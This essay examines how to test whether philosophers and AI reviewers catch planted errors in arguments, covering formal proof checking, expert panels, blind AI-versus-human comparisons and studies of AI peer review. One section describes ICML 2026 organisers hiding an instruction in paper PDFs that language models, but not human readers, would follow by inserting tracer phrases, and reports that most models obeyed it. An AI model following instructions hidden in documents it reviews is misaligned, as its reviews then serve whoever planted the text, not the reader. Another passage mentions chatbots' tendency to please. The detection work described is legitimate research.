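Nobody can know something and be mistaken about it. The error in the flawed passage is to infer from this that a juror who knows something had no chance of being mistaken. A juror may have good reason to believe a witness who tells the truth about where the defendant was but could easily have lied. That juror could have been mistaken but isn't, and may well know where the defendant was.

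Some philosophers think that knowing something requires being unable to be wrong about it. They would accept the flawed passage's claim about jurors but could still agree that the reason given for it is inadequate, since being right about something is different from being unable to be wrong. Many philosophers will also dispute the last sentence, but it is the same in both versions, so it can't explain a difference in how reviewers treat them.

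This error is harder to find than the one about signing because the flawed passage never uses the word "necessarily", its conclusion is plausible, and a charitable reader can easily read "could be mistaken" as "is sometimes mistaken" without noticing. In a thirty-page paper, experimenters could also put several paragraphs between "cannot be mistaken" and "could be mistaken".

### Can a computer confirm the flaw?

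One way to confirm a flaw is to translate the argument into a formal language and have a computer check it. Lean, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates to 2013, is a program that checks mathematical proofs this way. A small part of it called the kernel checks every step. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* explain that only the kernel has to be reliable, even when an unreliable AI model proposes the proof.

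Lean can handle arguments far too long for people to check. In November 2026, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, which he had found with Claude's help. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and expressed "full confidence" in the proof the next day. The argument about signing should be trivial for Lean to handle by comparison.

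But someone has to translate the argument into Lean first, and the translation can hide the error. Lean will accept the flawed version if the translator writes the first premise as K → □S, because the conclusion does follow from that premise, but not if she writes □(K → S). To choose correctly, she has to understand the scope of "necessarily", which is what the test is about. The lecture notes treat whether a translation is faithful as a separate question from whether the code passes the checker.

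Swartz warns that an argument can be valid even if its translation into a particular formal language is not. For example, "Diane planted only six rosebushes, so she planted fewer than eight" is valid, but a system that represents each sentence by a letter would turn it into "P, so Q", which is invalid because it leaves out the numbers. A formal proof of a faithful translation is therefore good evidence that the intact version is valid, but failure to find a proof is only weak evidence that the flawed version is invalid. To show invalidity, it is better to describe a possible situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, as the table of signing and knowing does. Lean can check that too, once someone has formalised it.

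Formalisation can also reveal flaws the experimenters did not plant. Early Greek proofs sometimes relied on hidden assumptions or misleading intuitions, which mathematicians later tried to remove by making every deduction explicit (Quanta Magazine, 2026). An argument that seems intact may have similar gaps, and writing out every premise is a good way to find them.

Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are developing Pensatura, a system to answer philosophical questions. Their work shows how much of a philosophical argument a formal check leaves unexamined. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) gives the example of an AI company deciding how much authority to give a research system that helped design its own evaluations. The proof assistant Lean might check whether a conclusion follows from stated premises about risk and responsibility, but it could not establish whether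 those premises are true or how much weight to give a test that the research system helped write.

The developers report that their prototype uses Lean only for the arguments it formalises. For every argument, it also records the premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, and people can object to that claim directly. It keeps improvements to an argument apart from what the author argued. This is the developers' own account of an unfinished system, but experimenters could keep similar records for their test texts. A record of the premises, how they are meant to support the conclusion, and the single planted change would show exactly what the reviewers were supposed to find.

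### Can a panel of philosophers confirm it?

Experimenters can also ask philosophers outside the main test whether the crucial step follows. This works for flaws that are hard to formalise, but only if the philosophers agree. Even mathematicians can disagree about a short proof, as 109 of them did when they judged a calculus argument.

In that study, Inglis and colleagues also found that applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. Those who rejected it were more confident in their judgement than those who accepted it, perhaps because they could point to the gap they thought they had found, while the others may have worried that they had missed one.

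The difference between pure and applied mathematicians suggests that a panel's verdict can depend on who is on it. Logicians might count a missing premise as an error when ethicists would regard it as obvious, so the panel should have a similar mix of specialities to the reviewers in the main test. The difference in confidence is a reason not to settle disagreements by a simple majority. If three panel members name a specific gap and seven see no problem, the experimenters should show the seven the objection and ask again.

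Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians reached a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid, but disagreed about one argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer. They also recognised that these two were unusual and that other mathematicians might judge them differently. Experimenters can therefore hope to find steps on which nearly all philosophers agree, but they can't assume which steps those are.

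The panel's question should also be narrow. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, asked mathematicians to assess the aesthetics, intricacy, precision and usefulness of a single proof, and found widespread disagreement on all four. Broad questions don't always produce disagreement. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, had 38 mathematicians compare several proofs of the same proposition and found extremely high agreement about which explained more. Comparing proofs may be easier than judging one alone, though the two studies also asked about different qualities. For a planted error, agreement that one version is better would not be enough, because the experimenters need to know that a particular step in the other version is wrong.

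The panel should not know who wrote the argument or whether its copy contains a planted error. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports interviews in which nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments attributed to other mathematicians or to students. Their judgements of identical arguments varied with the supposed author. A panel that knew the experimenters had altered a text might similarly reject a step it would otherwise accept.

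Suppose the experimenters use a flaw only if at least nine of ten panel members independently recognise it. If 95% of philosophers would recognise the flaw, it has about a 91% chance of passing. If only 70% would, it has about a 15% chance, so some disputed flaws will still get through. A separate group of philosophers should judge the intact step by a similar rule, because a step that many of them reject in both versions is useless for the test.

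### Errors that authors have conceded

A third source of flaws is the published record. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege that Frege's logical system led to a contradiction, and Frege agreed. Authors usually have strong reasons to defend their work, so a concession like this is good evidence that the error was real. The error is also of a kind that capable philosophers make.

Most concessions are less clear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Hasker revised his view of God's foreknowledge in light of another philosopher's criticisms. But a philosopher can revise a position because an objection showed that a step was invalid, or because she now finds a different premise more plausible. She may also be wrong to give up the original argument. Experimenters should use only cases in which the author identified the mistaken step, and should still ask a panel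 whether that step is mistaken.

Another problem with famous errors is that reviewers may recognise them. Experimenters can avoid this by making the same kind of mistake in a new argument on another subject. The passage about jurors does this with the mistake about signing.

### Are agreed errors too simple?

Requiring that nearly everyone recognise a flaw may exclude the mistakes that matter most in philosophy. Philosophers debating foreknowledge have spent decades on questions such as whether all of the past is fixed. A reviewer might catch every mistake about the scope of "necessarily" and still judge such questions poorly.

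We learn little about this kind of judgement from agreed errors, but errors that are easy to recognise in isolation can still be hard to find in a long paper. People sometimes miss a distinction even after it has been explained directly. In Reasonable Faith's *Foreknowledge and Fatalism Once More* (2021), correspondents of the philosopher William Lane Craig quote his argument that whatever God foreknows will happen, but not necessarily. They had debated the argument at length and were still struggling to see the difference between what will happen and what must happen.

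Philosophers seem to make this mistake too. Fallacy Files' *Fallacy of Modal Logic* describes errors involving necessity and possibility as quite frequent in philosophical argument. Its companion page, *Modal Scope Fallacy*, suggests that confusion about scope partly explains why people have mistaken knowledge for certainty since at least Plato. These are general impressions rather than counts, but they make the passage about jurors a reasonable imitation of a real philosophical mistake.

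The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and claims that the mistake escaped the medieval philosopher Maimonides and hundreds, perhaps many thousands, of other people. Maimonides argued that if God knows how a man will act, the man is compelled to act that way. This example is less certain than it looks, because the encyclopedia has to supply unstated premises before it can identify the mistake. A more charitable reader could instead supply the premises that God is infallible and the past is fixed, which would make the argument valid but leave its premises open to dispute. With a planted error, the experimenters don't have to guess what the author meant, because they wrote the step themselves.

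The best reply to the objection is that simple errors are most informative when reviewers miss them. If philosophers endorse the flawed passage about jurors as often as the intact one, even though almost all of them would recognise the mistake in isolation, their endorsements are probably not a good guide to subtler flaws. If they endorse the flawed passage much less often, that is good evidence that they check this kind of step, but only weak evidence that they would notice a missing counterexample or a doubtful premise about the past. Experimenters should therefore use several kinds of error and report the results for each separately.

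## What have blind comparisons of AI-written and human-written philosophy shown?

Two research teams have asked philosophers to judge AI-written and human-written answers without telling them which was which. One team asked them to identify the author, and the other asked them to rate the answers' quality. Neither team planted any errors, and a reader could do either task without working through an argument.

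### Which answer did Dennett write?

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, tested whether readers could tell the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answers from a language model's imitations. They further trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on most of Dennett's philosophical work (15 books and 269 articles).

Dennett answered ten questions on topics such as free will, God and the self, in 40 to 122 words each. The model answered every question four times. The researchers rejected answers that were too short, cut the others to about the length of Dennett's, and made the quotation marks and dashes uniform. They discarded two more answers, one because it described Dennett in the third person and one because it might offend, but never selected answers for quality. Readers saw all five answers to a question in random order and guessed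 which was Dennett's. They also rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how much it resembled what Dennett might say.

| Readers | Correct guesses | Expected by chance | Rating of Dennett's answers | Rating of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 experts on Dennett | 5.08 of 10 | 2 | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| 302 readers of Eric Schwitzgebel's blog | 4.81 of 10 | 2 | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| 98 people from a paid online panel | 1.20 of 5 | 1 | 3.11 | 3.08 |

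Most of the online panel had never heard of Dennett. The researchers had expected this, so they asked the panel to pick the answer by "the actual human philosopher" and to rate how much each answer resembled what a real philosopher might say. They gave each person only five of the questions because they thought the task might be tiring. The panel scored close enough to chance that its members may have been guessing. The researchers had predicted that the experts would be right at least 80% of the time, but the experts scored 51%. The blog readers, most of whom had advanced degrees in philosophy, did about as well.

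GPT-3 is several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence of how well philosophers would recognise a current system. The answers the experts chose are more useful here because they show how much identifying an author differs from checking an argument.

The experts did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, with 80% and 76% correct. Some readers had noticed that Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model nearly always used their surnames. The choice of name is a good clue to who wrote an answer, but not to whether its reasoning works.

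On the question of whether a robot could have beliefs, 11 of the 25 experts chose a model-written answer that some robots already have them. Only five chose Dennett's answer, in which he denied that today's smart machines have beliefs. Readers explained afterwards that his answer seemed to conflict with his early work, and Dennett told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence to it. The experts who guessed wrong may therefore have understood his philosophy very well.

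Another eight experts chose an answer arguing that a chess computer does not have a superior kind of inner representation that people lack, though nobody had suggested that it did. Schwitzgebel and colleagues think few humans would make this mistake. The experts weren't asked for their reasons, so they may have overlooked the mistake, or they may have noticed it and still thought the answer sounded the most like Dennett.

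In one answer about animal suffering, the model contradicted itself, writing that "You can't treat a dog badly" and, in the next sentence, that you can treat him well or badly. The experts gave this answer an average of 1.20 for resemblance to Dennett, one of the two lowest ratings in the study. We can't infer from the low rating that they noticed the contradiction, because the answer also included the claim that chimpanzees very probably can't suffer, which may have been enough to convince them that Dennett hadn't written it.

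Schwitzgebel and colleagues used the guessing task because philosophical quality is hard to measure directly. They reasoned that if readers can't distinguish a model's text from a leading philosopher's, that is some evidence that the text is good. The task does seem able to catch very bad texts, since experts would quickly recognise nonsense. But a perfect imitation of Dennett would include his mistakes, and a better argument than any of his might fail the test because it didn't sound like him.

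### Three years of anonymous ratings

In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), Meng, Ye and colleagues measured quality more directly. Every year from 2023 to 2025, they mixed AI-written answers with answers by philosophy professors, removed the names, and had people with a background in philosophy rate them.

The raters first proposed questions they thought would best distinguish a person from an AI system. One asked for a rigorous argument that we have free will, with its premises, inference and conclusion. Another asked how someone who thinks beauty is objective could explain why cultures disagree about it. The raters also designed the marking scheme, which gave each answer a score from 1 to 5 for accuracy, clarity, coherence, argumentative rigour, philosophical depth and originality.

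| Year | AI model | AI answers | Professors' answers | AI lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 | −0.60 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 | −0.07 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 | 0.44 |

In 2025 the AI answers scored higher in all six categories. Their lead was largest in coherence (4.7 versus 4.0), where full marks require elegant language and a sophisticated structure, and smallest in originality (3.8 versus 3.6). They scored 4.4 for argumentative rigour, compared with 3.9 for the human answers. Excluding clarity and coherence, the categories most directly concerned with the writing, reduces the AI lead only from about 0.43 to 0.38. Marks for good writing therefore don't account for most of the lead, unless the writing also raised the marks for reasoning.

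These results are weaker evidence than they look, mainly because the human and model answers were not matched by question. Eleven professors each answered one randomly chosen question a year, while the model answered every question, so the averages cover different sets of questions. The professors' average could be lower because more of them drew a hard question, such as the one about the nature of pain, than an easier one, such as the difference between Kant and the utilitarians. Comparing only the questions that both a professor and the model had answered would have been fairer, though it would have used very few answers.

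The professors' scores also rose by 0.46 over the three years, although the same eleven people took part throughout. They may have improved, but it seems at least as likely that the questions became easier or the raters more generous. Either change would probably have raised the model's scores too. This problem affects the model's lead over the professors less than its 1.5-point rise, but the lead also depends on who answered which questions.

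The professors' answers may also reveal little about what professors can do at their best. Participants received 40 yuan a year (about six dollars), so a busy professor might reasonably have spent very little time on an answer. Such answers are much easier to beat than the same people's published work.

Most of the raters were not established philosophers. The 16 people who began the study in 2023 included nine students and four professors. The number who took part in 2025 is unclear. According to the preprint's text, two people left in 2024 and two more in 2025, which would leave 12 raters, but its list of participants shows 14 for 2025, including five professors and one person who had missed 2024.

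Meng and colleagues report neither how much the ratings varied nor whether chance could explain the differences. They write in their methods section that the data analysis is still under way. They also include a chart of how long people, AI, and people working with AI took to complete a task, although the procedure they describe includes no such task. The lead of 0.2 for originality is far too small to rely on without knowing how much the ratings varied, though the preprint's main result could still be right despite these mistakes.

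### What the raters said about AI

The ratings conflict with what the same people said in interviews. They became more familiar with AI over the three years and came to see it as a useful tool, but by 2025 most denied that it could really think philosophically. One participant, who had tried to reduce a model's argument for free will to absurdity, complained that the model only repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory.

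A later version of the study appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 workshop, with four authors instead of the preprint's eight. Justin Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous, reports in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (2026) that they conclude participants kept fixed beliefs about AI while its performance improved. In interviews, the participants denied that AI had any standing as a philosopher, yet in the blind ratings they credited it with a kind of originality usually associated with human work. Weinberg suggests that some of this may be stubbornness and defensive goalpost-moving. The authors' kinder explanation is that the study led participants to think harder about what makes philosophy human, such as lived experience and a willingness to question one's own concepts.

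The participants may not have been inconsistent, because they marked whether a *text* showed original thought but were asked in interviews whether a *system* could think. Someone can give an AI-written answer 4 out of 5 for originality and still believe that nothing in the system understood it. The participant who challenged the argument for free will went beyond what the ratings required. He raised an objection and looked at how well the argument held up, which is much closer to checking the reasoning than awarding a mark is.

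### Could the raters tell which answers were AI-written?

Raters may still recognize AI-written text after the names are removed. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four human reviewers read research proposals without knowing how many were AI-written. On average, they correctly identified 79% of the AI-written proposals and 72% of the human ones. The most advanced AI models classified the proposals almost perfectly, so the text evidently contained more clues than the human reviewers used.

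Meng's raters had an even better chance of recognising AI-written answers. They had chosen questions that they thought would give the AI away, and they had read answers from earlier models in previous years. Recognising an answer could have biased their marks in either direction. They were sceptical about AI, so they might have marked down the answers they recognised, which would make the high scores more impressive. But in the interviews they also praised AI's competence in formal logic, and one said it was more accurate and stable than some students. A rater with that opinion might have assumed that the logic in a recognised answer was sound and given it a high mark for rigour without checking.

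The researchers could have asked for a guess about the source of every answer. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) describes a study that did this with 50 human and 50 AI essays on the same prompt, from university applicants with similar profiles. Five admissions officers gave a total of 460 ratings of the essays' quality and of how likely each was to be AI-written. Most of the officers could distinguish the two kinds of essay to some extent, but one rated nearly every essay "moderately likely human". With these guesses, researchers can at least compare the ratings of people who recognised the source with the ratings of people who didn't. They have to be cautious because a low opinion of a text can lead a reader to guess that an AI wrote it, as with the moral dilemmas that Garcia and colleagues studied.

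### Two contests with results still to come

The AI Philosophy Competition stopped accepting entries on 31 October 2026, and its results are due at the end of January 2027. According to Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*, the organisers, Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore, want to assess AI's philosophical abilities in a way that philosophers can follow. Entrants could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic. An AI system had to do most of the writing, though people could guide it, and entrants had to report how they produced each essay. The judges include the philosophers David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. The top three prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 for creative methods. Forethought funds the competition and also published Bentham's Bulldog's proposal that philosophers should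 grade AI systems.

The judges know that all the essays are largely AI-written and have no human-written essays to compare them with, so the ranking alone won't show how the best entries compare with papers by people. The winning essay may also be much better than what the same system usually writes, because an entrant could have had a model write a hundred essays and submitted the best three. Schwitzgebel and colleagues, by contrast, used the model's answers regardless of quality. The reports on methods should help readers judge how much credit belongs to the person who guided the model and chose the essay.

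The other contest does involve human-written essays. The Marc Sanders Foundation, which has long offered a prize for essays in the philosophy of mind, announced on 4 December 2026 that it would offer two in 2027. The traditional prize doesn't allow help from AI, while the new one, which the foundation describes as a one-time pilot, allows but doesn't require it (Weinberg, *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*, 2026). Both have a deadline at the end of February and a prize of $20,000, up from the usual $5,000. Weinberg thinks one aim of the new prize is to compare philosophers who work with AI to those who work without it. He places it among several recent projects on AI and philosophy, including a study of AI's philosophical skills that Daily Nous reported on 25 September 2026.

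Entrants for the new prize must remove anything from their essays that would reveal who they are, whether a language model helped, or which one. But a judge who knows which contest an essay belongs to will have a good idea whether AI was involved. The rule would be much more useful if the judges read the essays from both contests in one mixed pile, but the announcement does not say whether they will.

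Even then, a difference between the two groups of essays would be hard to interpret. Authors choose which contest to enter, and the foundation relies on them to disclose honestly how they used AI. The philosophers who choose the new contest may be more or less skilled than those who choose the old one, and some of their essays may involve no AI at all. If the AI-assisted winner is the better essay, this would show that at least one philosopher can do excellent work in a contest that allows AI, but not how much the AI contributed.

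### What can high ratings establish when no text has a known flaw?

| | Blinding | Human-authored controls | Planted errors | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel and colleagues | Yes; readers had to guess the author | Dennett's answers to the same questions, of similar length | None | None; some informal discussion afterwards |
| Meng and colleagues | Names removed; no record of raters' guesses | Professors' answers, but to only some of the questions | None | None for individual answers; yearly interviews about AI |
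| AI Philosophy Competition | No; judges know the essays are largely AI-written | None | None announced | None announced |
| Sanders prize for AI-assisted essays | Names and signs of AI use removed, but a separate contest | Essays for the traditional prize, not matched | None announced | None announced |

Suppose raters give a high mark for rigour to 80% of a model's answers. How many of the answers are well reasoned depends on how often these raters give high marks to good and bad reasoning. If *r* is the share of all answers that receive a high mark, *g* the share of well-reasoned answers that do, and *b* the share of badly reasoned answers that do, then the share of answers that are well reasoned is

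(*r* − *b*) / (*g* − *b*).

If careful raters give high marks to 90% of well-reasoned answers and 30% of badly reasoned ones, about 83% of the model's answers are well reasoned. If less careful raters give high marks to 85% and 75%, only half of the answers are well reasoned. If raters give high marks to 80% of both kinds, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the marks are compatible with any share of well-reasoned answers. Meng's study measured only the marks. To estimate the rates of high marks for well-reasoned answers (*g*) and badly reasoned ones (*b*), researchers need texts whose reasoning they already know to be good or bad, such as intact controls and texts with planted errors.

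The professors received lower marks than GPT-4.5 in 2025, so the raters weren't generous to everyone. The low marks for GPT-3.5 in 2023 also show that the raters didn't admire everything an AI system wrote. But GPT-4.5 both reasons and writes better than GPT-3.5, so the increase in marks could reflect either improvement. And if GPT-4.5's answers contained fewer obvious errors than the professors' but more subtle ones, raters who noticed only the obvious errors would have given it higher marks for rigour.

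Still, high blind ratings are evidence against some claims about AI. Despite the study's problems, Meng's results should reduce confidence that readers trained in philosophy would find AI-written answers plainly inferior to professors' answers once the names were removed. Ratings are also a reasonable way to learn which texts philosophers consider clear, interesting or worth discussing. They are a weaker guide to whether an argument contains a mistake, because that does not depend on philosophers' opinions in the same way.

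A low mark with a written reason can be more informative than a high one. If a rater objects that an argument for free will confuses "nobody forced me" with "I could have done otherwise", other philosophers can look at the passage and confirm the mistake. To check a mark of 5 for rigour, they would have to examine the whole argument. They will be able to do that with the winners of both Sanders prizes, because the journal *Analytic Philosophy* will publish the essays free to read. If someone then finds a serious error in the AI-assisted essay, the judges must have either missed it or not thought it important enough to deny the essay the prize.

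## What if the reviewer relies on an AI system to look for errors?

Suppose a philosopher receives the octopus argument with the stray "only", pastes it into an AI system and asks for mistakes. The system replies that the first premise makes suffering a requirement for having moral claims, so the conclusion doesn't follow. She copies this into her review. The objection locates the error, but it is evidence of what the system can do, and she may not have read the argument at all.

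A minority of such reviewers can distort a result. Suppose 100 philosophers each read a text with one planted error. Forty of them use a system that finds 70% of such errors, and the other 60 check for themselves and find 30%, roughly the rate at the BMJ. The experimenters receive 28 + 18 = 46 located objections. They might conclude that philosophers find nearly half of all errors, although most of the objections came from the system.

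An editor who only wants to know whether a paper is sound may not mind if a reviewer delegates the check to an AI system, since the system's check can be good. But ten philosophers who consulted the same system haven't given ten independent verdicts. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers grade AI systems, and if they delegate that grading, AI systems will already be grading each other at the first stage.

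### How often do reviewers delegate?

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, received 75,800 reviews of papers submitted for 2026. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, classified 15,899 of the reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all the reviews. Pangram has a commercial interest in such findings, but as a control it also ran its software on reviews from ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT.

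Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that the fully AI-generated reviews gave papers an average score of 4.4, compared with 4.1 for human-written ones. Pangram attributes the gap to chatbots' tendency to please, but the gap is small, and reviewers who have AI write their reviews may already be more lenient.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews on the 8,015 papers that had both. Average human scores would rank a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 82% of the time, and average AI scores would do so about 71% of the time. This doesn't establish that the human reviewers were more accurate, because the people who decided which papers to accept had seen the scores and may have discounted reviews that looked AI-written.

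Detection software can at best identify who chose the words of a review, not who found the error. It may flag a philosopher who finds the planted "only" herself and has a model tidy her English, and miss one who rewrites the AI system's objection in her own words.

The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used a method that doesn't depend on style, which its organisers describe in a statement, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). Some reviewers were banned from using language models at all, while others could use them to understand papers and polish reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rule had to work under the ban.

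The organisers compiled 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF to include both phrases in any review. The instruction was visible to a language model but not to a person reading normally. The chance of drawing a particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a review that contained both had almost certainly come from a model. People also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden instruction. The organisers calculate that the probability of wrongly flagging even one review was 0.0001.

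They caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models but used them in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. Authors who submitted a paper had to designate someone to review other papers in return, and 398 of the 506 had been designated this way. The organisers rejected the 497 papers that these 398 reviewers were responsible for.

The true number of violations was probably much higher. The method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and most of the models the organisers tested followed the instruction more than 80% of the time but not always. The method also catches only people who give a model the PDF and copy out its answer. Experimenters could hide similar phrases in their test texts if they could justify doing so to the reviewers. Finding the phrases in a review would then be good evidence that the reviewer had delegated the work to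 a model, but their absence would be little evidence against it.

### How many planted errors do AI systems find?

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through nine configurations of general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, so a reviewer who consulted several of them could catch many more errors than one who relied on only one.

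The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions, along with its disclosures about preregistration (filing a plan before a study begins). Without these, readers can't rule out that the researchers reported only the analyses that gave the results they wanted.

Litvak did not measure false positives. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about seven for every planted error it caught. Some of the comments that didn't match a planted error may have identified real flaws in the original papers, but nobody checked. A reviewer would have to assess about 50 comments per paper to pass on only the good ones, and would seem to object to everything if they passed on all of them.

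The figure of 71 also depends on how hard Litvak made the errors to find. The models caught nearly all of his first set, so he wrote subtler ones, partly by deleting text. He only spot-checked the final set, and a few of them may not be real errors.

### How can a computer plant errors?

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) automated the planting of errors. They took 623 papers from ICML 2025 and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 separately list each paper's main claims. For each claim, the model then rewrote one or more passages so that the paper no longer supported it, and explained the mistake. With the octopus argument, the model might list the conclusion that octopuses have moral claims on us and change "any being" to "only a being". Most of the later steps discard unsuitable errors.

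| Step | Errors left (Gemini) | Errors left (GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes an error against each claim | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| It discards changes that announce themselves as errors or only restate a limitation of the paper | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| It discards errors that it judges too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Software discards errors if it can't find the passage they are meant to replace | 2,971 | 1,358 |
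| The model searches the altered paper, and the researchers discard any error it finds | 1,560 | 632 |
| The researchers discard altered papers that they can't turn into a PDF | 1,287 | 468 |
| They keep one error per paper | 448 | 265 |

Each time the model judged or searched for errors, the researchers used a fresh copy without the context in which it had written them. People then checked a sample of 59 errors from each model and judged 53 of Gemini's and 57 of GPT-5's to be valid scientific errors.

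The researchers gave five models the finished papers and asked each model to list up to ten suspect passages per paper, with the most serious first. GPT-5 did best, including the error among its passages in 39.1% of the papers but ranking it first in only 9%. These rates are low partly because the researchers had excluded errors that a model found in the search step, about half of those that reached it.

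Experimenters who study philosophers could do the same and discard every planted error that current AI systems find. A philosopher who delegated the checking to one would then probably miss the errors that remain. But passages that aren't really wrong are especially likely to survive, since a good system shouldn't flag them, so a panel of philosophers would have to confirm that the remaining errors are real. Newer systems might also find errors that older ones missed, so the experimenters would have to repeat the search just before the study.

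Experimenters should also avoid altering published papers. Some BMJ reviewers found the original articles by searching the literature, and an AI system with web access could do the same and compare the two versions. Xi and colleagues chose recent papers so that the models were less likely to have seen the originals in training.

### Do errors in the same text affect each other?

People searching an image often miss a second target after finding the first. An AI reviewer might also find a blatant error and miss a subtle one nearby. This would matter for any benchmark that plants several errors in each copy to save money.

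In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. They made four copies of each paper. One had no planted errors, and the other three normally had four each, in the mathematics, numbers, citations and general content. The errors were subtle, clear or blatant, in varying combinations, so a subtle error appeared alongside blatant errors in some copies and milder ones in others.

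The AI reviewers found 47% of errors when the worst of the neighbours was subtle, 50% when it was clear, and 45% when it was blatant. The drop from 50% to 45% could easily be due to chance, though the data are also compatible with a drop of up to about 12 percentage points.

This is some evidence that the severity of one error doesn't greatly affect whether AI systems find another. It doesn't show that the number of errors is irrelevant, because every altered copy contained more than one error. To test that, the researchers would have needed 12 altered copies of each paper instead of three, which they couldn't afford. One error per text is still the safer choice, particularly with human reviewers.

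### Are AI reviewers swayed by names and prose?

If AI systems ignored an author's reputation, delegating the review might at least protect a philosopher from her own deference. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) took 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and planted 145 errors in 55 of them. Two models that anyone can download reviewed the papers with the authors hidden, with affiliations at highly ranked universities, or with affiliations at invented institutions with modest names.

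The affiliations made no clear difference to how many errors the models found and hardly affected the scores. One model's scores averaged 7.43 with hidden authors, 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with obscure ones.

However, these models hardly responded to the papers either. With the authors hidden, they gave every group of papers an average score between 7.0 and 8.1, including clearly rejected papers that human reviewers had scored 3.4 on average. They found only 12.1% of the planted errors, so a famous university could hardly have made them miss many more. The same problem affected the test with two famous surgeons. Alharbi's result is therefore weak evidence that a more capable AI reviewer would be unaffected by reputations.

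The evidence that AI reviewers respond to wording is better. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers without improving the science, and AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. Because the rewriting model was given an AI review of the original paper and could tailor its changes to the criticisms, the increase may overstate the effect of polish alone. Still, a philosopher who delegates to an AI system because she worries that good prose sways her may be relying on a system with the same weakness.

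### Why do detection rates differ so much?

Most philosophical errors are mistakes in reasoning, and the most relevant detection rate for these is one of the lowest. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, tested their own AI reviewer on papers with logical errors that Gurevych and another colleague had inserted for an earlier benchmark. It identified 27% of the errors, compared with 21% for the best competing system. But Fang and colleagues built it on a small model, so a leading commercial system might do much better.

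| Benchmark | Best share of errors found | What probably raised or lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 71% in astrophysics, 81% in machine learning | Strong 2026 models with detailed instructions to look for these kinds of error |
| Litvak | 71% | Strong 2026 models that could make dozens of comments per paper |
| Xi and colleagues | 39% | 2025 models limited to ten guesses, and errors that a model had already missed |
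| Fang and colleagues | 27% | A small model, and logical errors |
| Alharbi | 12%, or 22% with an instruction to verify claims (averages for two models) | Older models, first asked only for an ordinary review |

The share of errors found depends heavily on the model, even when everything else is the same. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence instruction to write a referee report. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

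The instructions can matter almost as much. When the researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, detailed instructions instead of that sentence, its detection rate rose from 28.8% to 61.0%. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran small programs to check the numbers, which it had never done with the short request. Two philosophers using the same AI system could therefore get very different help from it.

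AI systems also find some kinds of error more reliably than others. In the astrophysics papers, the researchers' own system, which has to open the cited papers, found 46.7% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. In machine learning, where the models' recall of the literature seems to be better, opening the cited papers gave no clear advantage. So a system that relies on memory might catch a confusion of Ockham with Boethius but miss a similar mistake about an obscure recent article.

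A published detection rate therefore does not reliably predict what a philosopher's AI system would find in a particular test. The experimenters should run their own texts, with and without the planted errors, through the systems that reviewers are likely to use. If those systems find nearly every planted error, a correct objection from an unsupervised reviewer is little evidence that she checked the reasoning herself.

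### What happens when the AI system is wrong?

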